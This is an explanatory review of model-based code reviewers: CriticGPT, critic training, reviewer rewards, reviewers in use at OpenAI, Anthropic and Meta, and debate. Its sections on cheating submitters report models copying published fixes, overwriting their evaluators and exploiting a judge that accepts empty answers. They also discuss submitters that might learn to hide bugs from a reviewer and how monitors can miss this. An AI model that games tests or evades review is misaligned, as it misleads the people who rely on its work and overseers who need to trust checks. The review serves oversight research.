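Reviewers can also be wrong when they all reject a finding. Agarwal's agents dismissed a flaw in lcms2, a colour-management library, because they thought that triggering it required a 174-megabyte file. Another agent, told to look for easier ways to trigger it, found one that needed only a 4.8-kilobyte file, and the flaw later received an official vulnerability number. Codex also caught some mistakes that Claude models shared, finding errors in three of 19 proposed fixes they had approved. Agarwal ran the project alone, changed the method along the way and did not test its parts separately,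 so these cases can't be used to estimate how often reviewers make such mistakes or how often another reviewer catches them.

Running code can also mislead. In Agarwal's work on wolfSSL, another encryption library, a test seemed to confirm a leak but had detected its own calculation. The OpenSSL test was more convincing because the claimed flaw required a visible difference between two responses, and there was none. Many disputes about patches concern what a program should do, such as whether a username may contain a plus sign, and running the program cannot settle them.

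## CriticGPT and later models trained to find faults in code

Most of the reviewers discussed so far were general-purpose models following a prompt, but developers can also train a model specifically to find faults. The best-known early example for code is OpenAI's CriticGPT, described in 2024, which learned from people's ratings of its critiques. Later reviewers mostly learn from test results, and some produce scores used to train the model that submits the patches.

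### Critiques of summaries

The method started with critiques of summaries in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022), which trained OpenAI models to imitate critiques that people had written. One summary placed a story in a medieval kingdom, and the critique pointed out that the setting was a video game. People who saw the models' critiques found about 50% more faults than people working alone. When a summary was written to mislead, they were about 50% more likely to find the intended fault.

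Saunders and colleagues also compared models' ability to detect flawed answers with their ability to explain the flaws. Larger models wrote more helpful critiques, but their ability to explain flaws did not clearly catch up with their ability to detect them. The models may have been able to detect faults that they did not describe.

### How OpenAI trained CriticGPT

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to code written by ChatGPT. CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4, reads a programming request and an answer, quotes passages from the answer and comments on each one.

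One request was for a function that opens files only inside the directory `/safedir`. ChatGPT's function checked whether the file's full path started with `/safedir`. CriticGPT pointed out that a directory with a similar name (for example, `/safedir_old`) would pass this check. It also criticized the function for opening files only for reading, although the request did not require anything else.

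The training had four steps:

1. Contractors edited ChatGPT's answers to insert subtle bugs, and described each bug as if they had found it in code review.
2. They compared four critiques of the edited code, three by models and one made from their own description. They rated whether each critique mentioned the inserted bug, missed anything serious, raised trivial points or invented problems, and how good it was overall.
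3. A second model, called a reward model, learned to predict the overall ratings.
4. CriticGPT wrote new critiques, the reward model scored them, and reinforcement learning made high-scoring critiques more likely.

To keep the bugs subtle, OpenAI gave the contractors a critic model and asked them to check that it missed each bug in at least one of three attempts. OpenAI updated this critic twice, so some later bugs were ones an early CriticGPT had missed.

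### Why OpenAI inserted bugs

Critiques of ordinary code are hard to rate because a contractor may not know whether an obscure complaint is true, or whether all the critiques missed something important. When a bug has been inserted, the contractor knows of at least one real fault and can check which critiques mention it. Contractors agreed with each other more on whether a critique mentioned the inserted bug than on any other question. Critics trained without inserted bugs did much worse in automated evaluations, probably because the ratings they learned from were less consistent.

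The label covers only the bug that the contractor inserted. ChatGPT may have left other bugs in the same answer, and a contractor who does not recognise one could rate a true complaint about it as invented.

Inserted bugs also differ from natural ones. McAleese and colleagues found that the inserted bugs were more severe and harder for people to spot than errors contractors had previously caught in ChatGPT's answers. CriticGPT was trained on the inserted bugs, so without the search step described below, it failed to mention many kinds of error that were rare among them.

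Neither set includes natural errors that nobody had noticed, so the results provide little evidence of how well CriticGPT finds such errors. These errors matter most for overseeing code that people cannot check.

McAleese and colleagues suggest training models to insert bugs, which might make the bugs more like a model's own mistakes. Later work shows this is difficult. In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025), one model both inserts and repairs bugs in real projects. With a simple prompt, its bugs became superficial one-line changes. The method therefore also turns the model's failed repairs into new bugs, which are presumably closer to real mistakes. *Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair* (2026) finds that bugs can become less realistic if they only have to make a test fail, and uses a set of reference bugs to prevent this.

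### Choosing how many faults to report

A critic that makes more complaints finds more real bugs but also raises more false ones. To control this trade-off, McAleese and colleagues added a search that runs each time CriticGPT reviews an answer. The search makes CriticGPT quote a passage, generates four possible continuations, and keeps the two that the reward model scores highest. It then extends those two in the same way. After four rounds, it has 4 + 3 × 8 = 28 critiques and picks the one with the highest value of:

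reward model's score + length modifier × number of highlighted passages

Suppose a program has three bugs and the search produces the following three critiques. The numbers are invented.

| Critique | Highlights | Bugs found | False complaints | Reward score | Total, modifier 0 | Total, modifier 0.35 | Total, modifier 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2.0 | **2.0** | 2.35 | 2.5 |
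| Medium | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1.4 | 1.4 | **2.45** | 2.9 |
| Long | 6 | 3 | 3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 2.3 | **3.2** |

With a modifier of 0, the search picks the short critique, which misses two bugs. At 0.35, it picks a critique that catches one of them but adds one false complaint. At 0.5, it picks a critique that catches both but adds two more false complaints.

The modifier therefore works much like a reviewer's strictness, and OpenAI can change it without retraining the model. McAleese and colleagues did not know which setting would produce the best training data, because testing each one would have meant collecting separate data and training a separate model. Their main results use a setting that gives about four highlights per critique.

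### What CriticGPT achieved

Contractors preferred CriticGPT's critique to a human contractor's in 63% of comparisons on code with naturally occurring errors. On code with inserted bugs, they preferred model critiques more than 80% of the time. Both CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT also caught many more of the inserted bugs than the human reviewers did. The catch rate is stronger evidence than the preferences, because preferences also depend on how a critique is written.

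The human reviewers had a median of five years' Python experience, could run the code and spent about 50 minutes on each answer. McAleese and colleagues think the reviewers did worse than the models mainly because they wrote fewer comments, and also because they sometimes did not know a particular library. The paper acknowledges that some people could surely have beaten the models.

OpenAI also gave contractors CriticGPT's comments to edit. The resulting critiques were more complete than those contractors wrote alone. They were no more complete than CriticGPT's own critiques but included fewer invented or trivial problems. Critiques by contractors working without a model included the fewest. The contractors editing CriticGPT's comments deleted them often and added their own less often, so they apparently helped mainly by removing bad complaints. This is encouraging for oversight because it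 suggests that people can recognise some false objections even when they would not have found the real bugs themselves.

McAleese and colleagues also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers that a person had rated "flawless", most of which were not about code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, second reviewers who saw its critique substantially lowered the rating in 24% of cases. Without critiques, second reviewers rated similar answers that poorly only 6% of the time. The comparison probably overstates the benefit, because the 24% covers only answers in which CriticGPT reported a problem. A persuasive but false critique could also have lowered some ratings.

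### Where the critiques did not help

McAleese and colleagues used difficult programming-contest problems to test whether a model's critiques help people judge code correctly, rather than just write better critiques. Contractors saw two solutions to a problem, one that passed the tests and one that failed, each with a model's critique. They had 20 minutes to pick the correct one and could not run the code. The critiques did not significantly improve their accuracy.

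The researchers needed many attempts per problem to get solutions that were hard to tell apart, but they generated only one critique per solution. They suspect this imbalance was the reason. They also used an early critic without the search step, so a better critic might have helped. This experiment resembles real oversight more closely than the others, because the contractors did not already know where a bug was.

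CriticGPT's other tests used short answers, averaging fewer than 400 tokens, that were at least half Python. CriticGPT could not open other files or search a repository. A bug spread over several files may be hard to describe by quoting one passage. McAleese and colleagues never trained a code-writing model on the improved ratings, so they could only assume that better critiques would lead to better code. Trębacz and colleagues later built the reviewer that OpenAI uses on its own pull requests.

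Researchers also need to check whether a critic rejects a program for the right reason. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) provides 1,266 usable arguments about proposed Python solutions, with notes by experts. Some arguments correctly call a solution flawed but identify the wrong error. A model that only checks the verdict would accept these arguments, and a developer who followed them would change the wrong code.

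### Learning from test results

Human ratings are slow and expensive, so later methods mostly train critics with tests. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, reward a critic when a second model uses its critique to correct a program. The critics also helped models stronger than the one they had trained with, and repeated rounds of critique and revision more than doubled the success rate in the best case. However, a critic could earn this reward by supplying a new solution without explaining the fault. That would help the submitter but not a person deciding whether to trust the code.

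Training a model to critique code can also improve the code it writes. *Critique-Coder* (2025) added critique tasks to a small model's ordinary reinforcement learning. The model scored 59.0 on LiveCodeBench, 2.4 points higher than with ordinary reinforcement learning alone. Training only on critiques gave worse results than ordinary reinforcement learning.

*Scalable Supervision for Software Agents via Patch Reasoning* (2025) trained a reviewer model for patches to whole projects, using 14,628 patches that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had written for 2,438 issues. The model is given a group of patches for the same issue and picks out the correct ones. Its reward depends on the share of patches it judges correctly, so a lucky guess about one patch earns only part of the reward.

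These methods avoid the inconsistency of human ratings but depend on the quality of the tests. If a wrong patch passes weak tests, it is labeled correct, and the reviewer learns to accept that kind of mistake.

### Using a reviewer's score to train a submitter

A reviewer's score can also serve as the reward when a submitter learns by reinforcement learning. In one common method, the submitter writes several patches for the same issue and the reviewer scores each one. Training then makes each patch more or less likely according to its advantage:

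advantage = (patch's score − group's average score) ÷ standard deviation of the group's scores

Suppose four patches score 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. Their advantages are about 1.5, 0.4, −0.7 and −1.1. If the first patch is wrong but looks convincing, training moves the submitter most strongly towards that mistake.

A reviewer that is good at choosing the best patch may still work badly as a reward for training. *SWE-RM* (Shum, Hui and colleagues, 2025) compared two reviewers that improved results by 4.7 and 4.5 points when they picked one attempt out of many. Training with the first as the reward produced steady improvement, while training with the second became unstable and collapsed. Picking one attempt requires only the top score to be right, but training uses all the scores. The second reviewer was worse overall at separating passing attempts from failing ones, and its scores matched actual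 success rates much less closely.

Shum and colleagues then trained a better reviewer, SWE-RM, which gives a score between 0 and 1, and combined this score with test results. A patch that passed the tests received 1 plus the score, a finished patch that failed received only the score, and an unfinished attempt received the score minus 0.5. SWE-RM could rank passing patches against each other but could not place a failing patch above a passing one. This limits the damage from its mistakes, although a wrong patch that passes the tests still receives at least 1.

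The submitter solved 54.8% of SWE-bench Verified tasks when trained on the combined reward and 51.8% when trained on tests alone. The difference is only about 15 tasks, but the combined reward also gave the best results on four other benchmarks. When trained on SWE-RM's score alone, the submitter improved quickly at first but ended up doing worse than with the combined reward.

In *Dockerless*, Zeng, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained a reviewer for projects whose tests are difficult to set up. It writes two to four questions about a patch, such as whether it could break other code, and sends helper agents to search the project for answers. It never runs the patch. On SWE-bench Verified patches, it scored a passing patch higher than a failing one 81% of the time, compared with 76% for GPT-5.4. One patch to the plotting library Matplotlib fixed a colour setting with code structured differently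 from the golden patch. It passed the tests, but an earlier trained reviewer scored it 0.035, while Dockerless scored it 0.996.

The table shows how many tasks a small Qwen model solved after training with each reward.

| Training | SWE-bench Verified | Multilingual | Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 60.6% | 47.7% | 35.3% |
| Dockerless as reward | 62.0% | 50.0% | 35.2% |
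| Test results as reward | 62.4% | 51.3% | 35.7% |

Zeng and colleagues conclude that Dockerless comes close to replacing the tests. But even the tests added only 0.4 to 3.6 points, so this experiment could not have revealed a large difference between the two rewards. Dockerless also needs the golden patch to write its questions and judge a patch. It can reduce the cost of training on problems that people have already solved, but in its current form it can't review a patch for a problem that no one has solved yet.

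### Submitters that learn to cheat

Tests can also reward a submitter for cheating. In *The Verification Horizon*, Alibaba's Qwen team (2026) found that its Qwen-Turbo model sometimes passed tests by looking up the original pull request or the published fix. The team added a monitor that records the agent's commands, the files it opens and its network use, and compares them with a list of suspicious patterns. Training penalises attempts that match. Another agent regularly inspects recent attempts for new tricks to add to the list.

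The table shows averages over three versions of SWE-bench. The last row adds the two above it.

| Share of attempts | Trained without monitor | Trained with monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed without a flagged shortcut | 40.2% | 60.5% |
| Passed with a flagged shortcut | 28.6% | 0.6% |
| Passed in total | 68.8% | 61.1% |

The model trained without the monitor passed more tests overall. A developer who looked only at the test results would have chosen it, even though it solved far fewer tasks without a flagged shortcut. Reviewing its patches might not have revealed the problem either, because a copied fix can be correct. But copying doesn't work on new issues, which have no existing fix.

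The 0.6% is probably too low, because the monitor that counted the shortcuts was also used to train the model. Any shortcut the monitor misses counts as an honest success. The Qwen team does not report an independent check.

Model reviewers had other weaknesses. When a model judged web pages from their code and screenshots, the model writing the pages learned to raise its score by writing longer and longer code. Scoring how each page behaved when a program clicked through it avoided this problem and gave better results.

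The Qwen team also built an agent to evaluate entire programs written from a description. The agent often read the code without running it. It sometimes repaired the program before grading it, or explained away a failing test. With better instructions, it picked the best of up to four programs 67.4% of the time, up from 57.9%, but an even more detailed set of instructions lowered the rate to 59.6%.

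When the Qwen team used such an agent to select training examples, the trained model scored 23.5, compared with 21.6 for a model trained on the same number of randomly chosen examples. Training on all the examples, about twice as many, gave a score of 24.8.

The Qwen team considers users the most faithful judges of whether code does what they wanted. It extracted signs of approval and disapproval from engineers' conversations with a coding assistant, and training on them raised the score on an internal benchmark from 14.8% to 28.1%. But users can complain only about faults they notice, so a model trained this way to write patches could still learn that hidden faults go unpenalized.

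### Training against a fixed reviewer

A reviewer's error rates can change once a submitter trains against it. Suppose a submitter writes 60 correct patches and 40 wrong ones. The reviewer catches 38 of the wrong patches but accepts the other two, which use a trick that always fools it, so its false acceptance rate is 2 ÷ 40 = 5%. Training rewards both the correct patches and the trick. If the submitter then writes 50 correct patches and 50 wrong ones that use the trick, the same reviewer accepts all 100, and its false acceptance rate rises to 100%.

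Such consistent mistakes are more dangerous than random ones because the submitter can learn to exploit them. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a survey of this problem, describes an experiment in which a model judged mathematical answers and training collapsed in five of ten runs. The submitter had learned that the judge accepted empty answers, which made up 88% of the false acceptances. In another experiment, a small model that could overwrite its own evaluator cheated 99.9% of the time and solved only 1.2% of problems. But in a third experiment, only two of eight models learned to overwrite a test program. When six models were first trained on examples that included a little cheating, two began to cheat and the other four cheated little or not at all.

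Researchers disagree about how to respond to detected cheating. The Qwen team penalises attempts that match its list, but Lu, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Online Environment Repair for Coding Agents*, warn that penalties can teach a model to disguise its shortcuts while the fault in the tests remains. Good work can also be penalised by mistake. They propose leaving the reward for the detected attempt unchanged and repairing the tests during training, which stops the trick from working without giving the model a reason to hide it. However, the model still earns a reward for cheating until the repair is ready.

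The repairs need checking too. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) found that 61.9% of the tests that models wrote to close such gaps failed on the golden patch. A model judge also classified certain tests as accepting the golden patch and blocking a wrong one. Of the 61 classifications that could be checked by running the tests, 30 were false. The judge marked seven faulty tasks as fixed, but only one was.

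Another option is to keep training the reviewer as the submitter changes. *ExecuCritic* (2026) trains its critic on the submitter's latest programs so that it learns to recognise the submitter's current mistakes. The Qwen team likewise argues that no fixed reward can remain effective as a submitter improves. But updating a reviewer requires knowing which of the patches it accepted were wrong. ExecuCritic uses hidden tests for this, and Lu and colleagues run the code to look for signs of cheating. If a submitter makes a mistake that neither the tests nor the people can detect, further training may teach the reviewer to accept it.

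## Code reviewers in daily use at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta

OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta run model reviewers on much of their own code. This code has no golden patch or hidden tests to show which verdicts were right, so the companies judge the reviewers by whether the author changes the code, whether someone later has to undo the patch (a revert), and whether the patch causes an outage or other incident. Nearly all the figures come from the companies themselves.

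### What OpenAI's reviewer can see

The most detailed account of such a reviewer comes from Trębacz and colleagues (December 2025). They trained the reviewer as part of GPT-5-Codex and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, OpenAI's coding models at the time. It can open any file in the project and run the code, whereas CriticGPT could read only the answer it was reviewing. According to OpenAI's *Introducing upgrades to Codex* (2025), the new reviewer also compares the stated purpose of a pull request with what the patch does.

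Most earlier tools gave the model only the changed lines, sometimes with a little of the surrounding code. This is quick, but a patch can break code that it does not touch. For example, a patch might make a search function return an empty list instead of Python's `None` when it finds nothing. The changed lines look fine, but a reviewer that can search the project may find another file that shows a "no results" message only when the function returns `None`, and it can run that code to confirm that the message no longer appears. Searching the project also prevents false alarms. A reviewer that sees only the changed lines may warn that a value could be missing when the calling code has already checked for it.

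When Trębacz and colleagues gave GPT-5 the whole project and let it run code, it caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms. Training it specifically for review helped further. They report only the combined effect of seeing the whole project and running code, so it is unclear how much each contributed. The evidence also depends on experienced engineers' grades of comments on open-source projects. In a talk about the work, Trębacz said that even these engineers find it very hard to tell whether a comment is right when the code is not their own.

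### When a comment is worth posting

Choosing which suspected bugs to report involves a tradeoff between precision, the share of a reviewer's comments that are right, and recall, the share of real bugs it reports. Instructions alone can shift the balance. A model told to share as many findings as possible reports more bugs and more false alarms than one told to report only critical findings it is certain about. OpenAI accepted lower recall in exchange for higher precision, because developers may switch off a noisy reviewer, and it would then catch no bugs. Projects can also set their own review rules, as OpenAI's *Review GitHub pull requests with Codex* explains.

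Trębacz and colleagues express the aim as a formula for the expected value of a comment:

value = P(correct) × C_saved − C_verification − P(incorrect) × C_false alarm

C_saved is the harm avoided if the comment is right, C_verification is the effort a person spends checking it, and C_false alarm is the damage done if the comment is wrong. The table gives worked examples for four comments, with invented values in minutes of an engineer's time.

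| Comment | P(correct) | C_saved | C_verification | C_false alarm | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likely crash | 50% | 120 | 10 | 20 | +40 |
| Unlikely crash | 20% | 120 | 10 | 20 | −2 |
| Possible security hole | 5% | 3,000 | 10 | 20 | +121 |
| Typo in a code comment | 100% | 1 | 2 | 20 | −1 |

A comment is worth posting when its value is above zero, which means when

P(correct) > (C_verification + C_false alarm) ÷ (C_saved + C_false alarm)

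If checking cost nothing, this would be the earlier threshold rule for rejecting a patch. With the costs in the table, a warning about a crash is worth reporting if it has at least a 21% chance of being right, and a warning about the security hole needs a 1% chance, so the formula does not always favour precision. A reviewer that reported only what it was certain of would leave out the security warning, the most valuable comment in the table. The drawback of reporting it is that 19 out of 20 such warnings would be false.

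The time it takes to check a comment matters most for oversight. Trębacz recalled several comments that looked wrong at first and proved right only after about an hour of study. If checking takes 60 minutes instead of 10, a warning about the crash needs a 57% chance of being right. The formula does not cover a person who cannot check the comment and can only obey or ignore it.

### What the field data leave out

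By October 2025, OpenAI's reviewer was handling every pull request inside the company and more than 100,000 a day from outside it. It commented on 36% of the pull requests written entirely by Codex. Authors changed the code in response to 46% of those comments, compared with 53% of the comments on pull requests written by people.

A changed line does not prove that the comment identified a real bug. An author may accept a harmless suggestion because that is quicker than arguing, and sometimes the author has not looked at the suggestion. Trębacz and colleagues note that Codex often helps make the changes. *A practical guide to shipping with Claude Code* (Osmani, 2026) describes a similar practice at Anthropic, where an agent may fix what a reviewer found before the author returns to the pull request, so the change shows only that one model acted on another's comment. An author may also leave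 a line unchanged when the comment was correct, either because they postponed the fix or because they misjudged the comment, as Trębacz did. More than 80% of reactions to the comments were positive, but this excludes developers who did not react.

None of these numbers measures how many bugs the reviewers miss. Suppose two reviewers examine the same code, which contains 100 bugs. One reports 90 and the other 30, and each raises one false alarm for every bug it reports. If authors fix the real bugs and ignore the false alarms, both reviewers have half their comments acted on. OpenAI's reviewer made no comment on 64% of Codex's pull requests, and nobody knows how many of those contained bugs. Shen and colleagues could count misses in their Django experiment only because stronger tests had already identified wrong patches.

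Trębacz and colleagues say that fewer merged pull requests now need a follow-up bug fix. This is closer to measuring missed bugs, but they give no figures, and the models that write the code were improving too, which could also explain the drop.

### Whether checking is cheaper than writing

Trębacz and colleagues tested their claim that refuting a patch takes less work than writing one. They collected issues that an earlier reviewer model had reported and people had confirmed, then gave GPT-5.1-Codex different amounts of computation to find them again. It found a large share of the serious issues with a small fraction of the tokens the submitter had used.

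This supports the claim for bugs that a reviewer of this kind can find. The test set leaves out bugs that the earlier model missed or that people failed to confirm, and those are probably harder to find. The cost covers the reviewer's tokens but not the time people spent confirming the issues. Trębacz and colleagues say a larger budget mainly reduced false alarms, but they acknowledge that this test cannot show whether a new finding is right. A comment that matches nothing in the set could be a false alarm or a bug that nobody had noticed.

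The reviewer also found fewer of the known issues in code that Codex had written than in human-written code, and its recall fell faster as the budget shrank. Trębacz and colleagues suggest that the two kinds of code may differ in how hard they are to check. A model's bugs may be subtler because the model has already fixed the obvious ones, or the reviewer may share the misunderstandings that caused them. Either explanation would be a problem for oversight, because checking has a smaller advantage over writing for the code that people most need help with.

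### Separate checkers for training and for daily use

OpenAI uses different checkers to train Codex and to review pull requests. More false alarms are acceptable in training, and the training checker can have extra information about the task, so it does not have to infer what the developer wanted. The deployed reviewer has to work with vague requests and each project's own conventions. Trębacz and colleagues also warn that a submitter trained too hard to satisfy one checker may pick up habits such as writing overly cautious or stylised code, which would frustrate users and make the code harder to review.

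Keeping the deployed reviewer separate from the training checker should also make evasion harder, since a trick that fools the checker may not fool the reviewer. But Codex uses the same underlying model to write and review code, and Trębacz said in the talk that this creates a risk that the submitter will evade the reviewer by default. This could happen without intent, since training also rewards code with faults that the checker misses.

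To watch for evasion, OpenAI compares how often the reviewer finds useful issues in Codex's pull requests and in people's. Trębacz and colleagues conclude from the 46% and 53% figures that the reviewer "remains similarly effective" on both. These figures are a poor test of evasion because they cover only the comments the reviewer made. A submitter that had learned to hide half its bugs would receive fewer comments, but authors might act on the same share of them. The 36% comment rate would fall, but it would also fall if Codex wrote fewer bugs. Planting known bugs in Codex's patches would not show whether it evades review, because those would not be bugs it had learned to hide. A better check would be for people to examine a random sample of the patches that received no comment, using tests and tools that Codex had not trained against.

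### How Anthropic reviews Claude Code

Anthropic began selling its internal reviewer in March 2026. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) reports that a team of agents examines each pull request, and that the company built the reviewer because code output per engineer had grown 200% in a year. InfoQ (2026) reports that the share of Anthropic's pull requests with substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54%, and that engineers marked fewer than 1% of the findings as incorrect.

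Anthropic's 1% measures something different from OpenAI's results, where code authors left the code unchanged after about half the comments. If an engineer ignores a false alarm without marking it, the comment counts as a success in Anthropic's figure and as a failure in OpenAI's. According to The Decoder's *Claude Code gets parallel AI agents that review code for bugs*, an average review by Anthropic's agents cost $15 to $25, over a hundred times as much as Opus 5.5's high-effort reviews in the Django experiment, though the Django patches were probably much smaller than many real pull requests.

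Wang (2026), in *How the Claude Code team does code review*, describes what the team behind Claude Code had built around this reviewer by October. Claude writes about 90% of the product's code, and a change passes through several layers:

1. Before opening a pull request, Claude runs the tests, and another agent reviews the patch in a fresh session.
2. CI runs on the pull request. Several agents look for bugs in parallel, other agents vote on each finding, and a separate review covers security. An unresolved finding from either review blocks the merge.
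3. A classifier estimates the risk and decides whether zero, one or two people must approve. Some parts of the code always need a person.
4. After the merge, Anthropic's employees use the new version first, and the team can quickly switch off or undo a faulty change.

The team aims for most pull requests to merge with at most one person involved, who may be the author. It measures the time people spend on review and treats revert and incident rates as a limit. If those rates rise, the team has only moved the work from reviewing to repairing. Wang argues that asking whether a person read the code matters less than asking what could go wrong and which check would catch it.

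Anthropic's customers have a more cautious default. In the product that Anthropic's *Code Review* documents, findings neither approve nor block a pull request.

In *Claude Reviewing Claude*, the developer paddo (2026) objects that every reviewer in this process is Claude, so the voting agents may share blind spots. The developer also praises two safeguards. After one pull request went through more than 50 rounds of review overnight, Anthropic capped reviews at three rounds, after which the author has to rethink the change. The team also turns each past incident into a test case and keeps a change to the reviewer only if it improves the reviewer's score. These test cases provide the most direct measurement of missed bugs in the three companies' accounts, although they cover only bugs that caused noticeable harm.

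### How RADAR merges patches without a person

Meta's system goes further in removing people from review. Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta*, describe RADAR, which selects patches that seem safe and can merge them with no human review. For patches that come from Meta's own code-editing agent, it works roughly as follows:

1. **Track record.** The type of task must have caused no production incidents in the past 60 days, with few reverts and few rejections by people.
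2. **Fixed rules.** RADAR excludes open-source code, code covered by financial-reporting law and patches that need special review.
3. **Risk score.** A separate model, which Meta (2025) describes as a fine-tuned version of its Llama language model, estimates how likely the patch is to cause an incident. Depending on the task's record, only the safest 20% or 50% of patches continue.
4. **Model review.** A reviewer reads the patch and must be at least 8 out of 10 confident that it is safe. Any warning sign, such as a suspected bug or a large restructuring, sends the patch to a person.
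5. **Delay.** The patch waits for a set period, during which a person can still reject it.

The rules for people's own patches are stricter, and by default only the safest 5% qualify. Some mechanical edits have looser rules. If a program makes the same change everywhere, people approve the program once and no model reviews the individual patches.

RADAR had reviewed 535,290 patches and merged 331,720 of them. Adams and colleagues report that the revert rate for these patches was a third of the rate for other patches, and the incident rate was a fiftieth. They appear to calculate both rates over all the patches RADAR reviewed, including those it did not merge. Some of those may never have been merged, and an unmerged patch cannot cause an incident. Counting only the patches RADAR merged could make both rates up to 1.6 times as high, but they would still be well below the rates for other patches.

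Meta also relaxed one risk threshold so that the safest 50% of patches qualified instead of the safest 25%. Adams and colleagues conclude that this increased the number of approvals without making the code less safe. They report a 60% approval rate after the change but no rate from before it. They also do not split revert and incident rates by period, so their figures do not show whether either became more common after the change.

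### Better review or safer patches

RADAR picks the patches least likely to cause incidents, so its low incident rate does not show that it reviews better than a person. An older Meta experiment, reported in *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk* (Abreu, Murali and colleagues, 2024), gives an idea of how much this selection matters. It ranked past patches by risk, using a simple statistical model with inputs such as the number of files changed and the author's experience. The riskier half contained 84.6% of the patches that had caused severe incidents, and the safer half the other 15.4%. The safer half's rate of severe incidents was therefore less than a fifth of the riskier half's, even though Meta's normal process put both halves through human review.

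Selection could easily account for RADAR's lower revert rate. The fiftyfold difference in incident rate is too large for this risk score alone to explain, but RADAR's other rules also select safe patches. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that Meta did not assign patches to RADAR at random, so other differences between the groups may explain the results. A footnote reports that experts examined every incident and apparently concluded that a human reviewer would not have caught any of them. This evidence is more relevant, but the experts made that judgment in hindsight, and Adams and colleagues do not say how many incidents there were.

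Anthropic's figures raise the same problem. Wang reports that between June and September 2026 the number of merged pull requests to Claude Code more than doubled, while the share that the team had to revert fell by more than 40%. The share could fall because the team merged more small routine changes, even if no kind of change became safer. Suppose the team merged 1,000 pull requests in June and reverted 20, or 2%. In September it merged another 1,000 changes of the same kinds, again with 20 reverts, plus 1,000 small routine changes with four reverts. The revert rate would then be 24 out of 2,000, or 1.2%, which is 40% lower than in June even though the number of reverts rose.

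The review process may still have improved, and so may the code that Claude writes. Anthropic could check by comparing changes of similar size and risk from the two periods. It would also have to count faults that may not appear as reverts, such as those the team dealt with by switching off a feature or writing a second fix.

Meta could get a clearer answer by randomly selecting some of the patches that RADAR is about to approve, sending them to human reviewers instead, and comparing incidents and reverts in the two groups. Incidents are rare, so this would take many patches, but RADAR reviews up to 25,000 a day. The result would apply only to low-risk patches, so it would not show how well a model reviews difficult ones.

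### Relying on a clean review

Trębacz and colleagues call over-reliance a serious risk, because teams may treat a review with no comments as a guarantee that the code is safe. Trębacz said in the talk that OpenAI had already begun to see this happen, though the number of bugs that got through did not yet suggest a large problem.

Over-reliance can cancel out the benefit of a good model reviewer. Suppose a person reading carefully catches 60% of bugs and a model catches 50%, with its misses independent of the person's. If the person still reads carefully after the model is added, they catch 60% of the bugs the model missed, and together they catch 80%. If the person sees a clean review and only skims, catching 20% of the bugs the model missed, the total is 60%. That is the same as without the model, even though the pull request shows two approvals.

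In 2025, OpenAI recommended Codex as an additional reviewer, not a replacement for people. The companies have since given their models more authority over company code. Four Signals' *OpenAI gave an AI the power to block its own engineers' code* (2026) reports that OpenAI now lets a model block a change. An engineer whose change is wrongly blocked will probably complain, so that mistake is fairly easy to notice. Wrong approvals are harder to notice in Anthropic's lowest risk tier and Meta's automatic merges, where a review that finds no problems can be the final decision.

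People at these companies still control the process by choosing the thresholds, deciding which code always needs human review, and responding when something breaks. This oversight works best for faults that show up quickly and are easy to undo. If nobody exploited a security hole for a year, it would not affect the revert or incident rate that year, and the system that missed it would look safe enough to be given more patches to review.

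People who read less of the code are also less able to step in. Wang notes that another purpose of review is to spread knowledge of the code through the team. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports the Claude Code team's claim that nobody keeps a complete picture of the code in mind. Adams and colleagues think Meta has lost little knowledge so far, because the patches RADAR handles differ from those people usually review. They think this could change as RADAR takes on more patches.

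## Debate between models about whether code is correct

An engineer has to decide whether a reviewer model's comment is right, which sometimes took Trębacz an hour. Debate is meant to make such decisions easier by giving a second model an incentive to point out the first one's mistakes. Few experiments have tested debate on code, and their results are mixed.

### The argument for debate

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a training game. Two models each answer a question, then take turns making short statements. A person then decides which model gave the most useful true information, and that model wins while the other loses. Neither model has to defend a falsehood, and both may give the same answer. If honest play wins, training on many such games should make the models honest.

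The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". This requires that the judge find a true objection easier to confirm than a false one. If a false objection to a correct patch sounds as convincing as a true objection to a wrong patch, the more persuasive model may win whether or not it is right. Irving and colleagues say that only experiments can show whether the claim holds in a particular setting.

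One debate protocol for checking long calculations suits computer programs well. Suppose Alice says that a program will print 500 after a million steps, and Bob says it will not. Alice states what the program's memory contains halfway through. Bob says which half contains her mistake, Alice states the memory at the middle of that half, and they continue. After 20 rounds they disagree about a single step, such as whether the program added 7 and 5 correctly. The judge can check that step without understanding the program. The protocol works only if the program behaves the same way every time.

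Irving and colleagues also compare debate with classes of problems in complexity theory. Let H be a judge that can make only quick checks, q the question and x an answer. If one model submits an answer alone, the judge can settle questions of the form "there is an x that H accepts". If a second model can raise an objection y, the form becomes:

∃x ∀y: H(q, x, y) = 1

In code review, this would mean there is a patch x that the judge still accepts after hearing any objection y. Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for every". With enough turns and perfect debaters, a judge limited to quick checks could settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. Real models do not play perfectly, so Irving and colleagues treat this only as an analogy.

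The experiment in "AI safety via debate" used images of handwritten digits. An image classifier that saw six random pixels identified 59% of the digits. When two debaters chose the pixels and argued for different digits, the classifier picked the right one 89% of the time. The debaters could choose misleading pixels but could not lie about their values. Debaters arguing about a program can lie about what it does unless someone runs it.

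### Flaws that neither debater can find

In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano tested debate with human debaters and judges and found a serious weakness. A dishonest debater can make an "obfuscated argument", a long argument that must contain a mistake, although neither side knows where.

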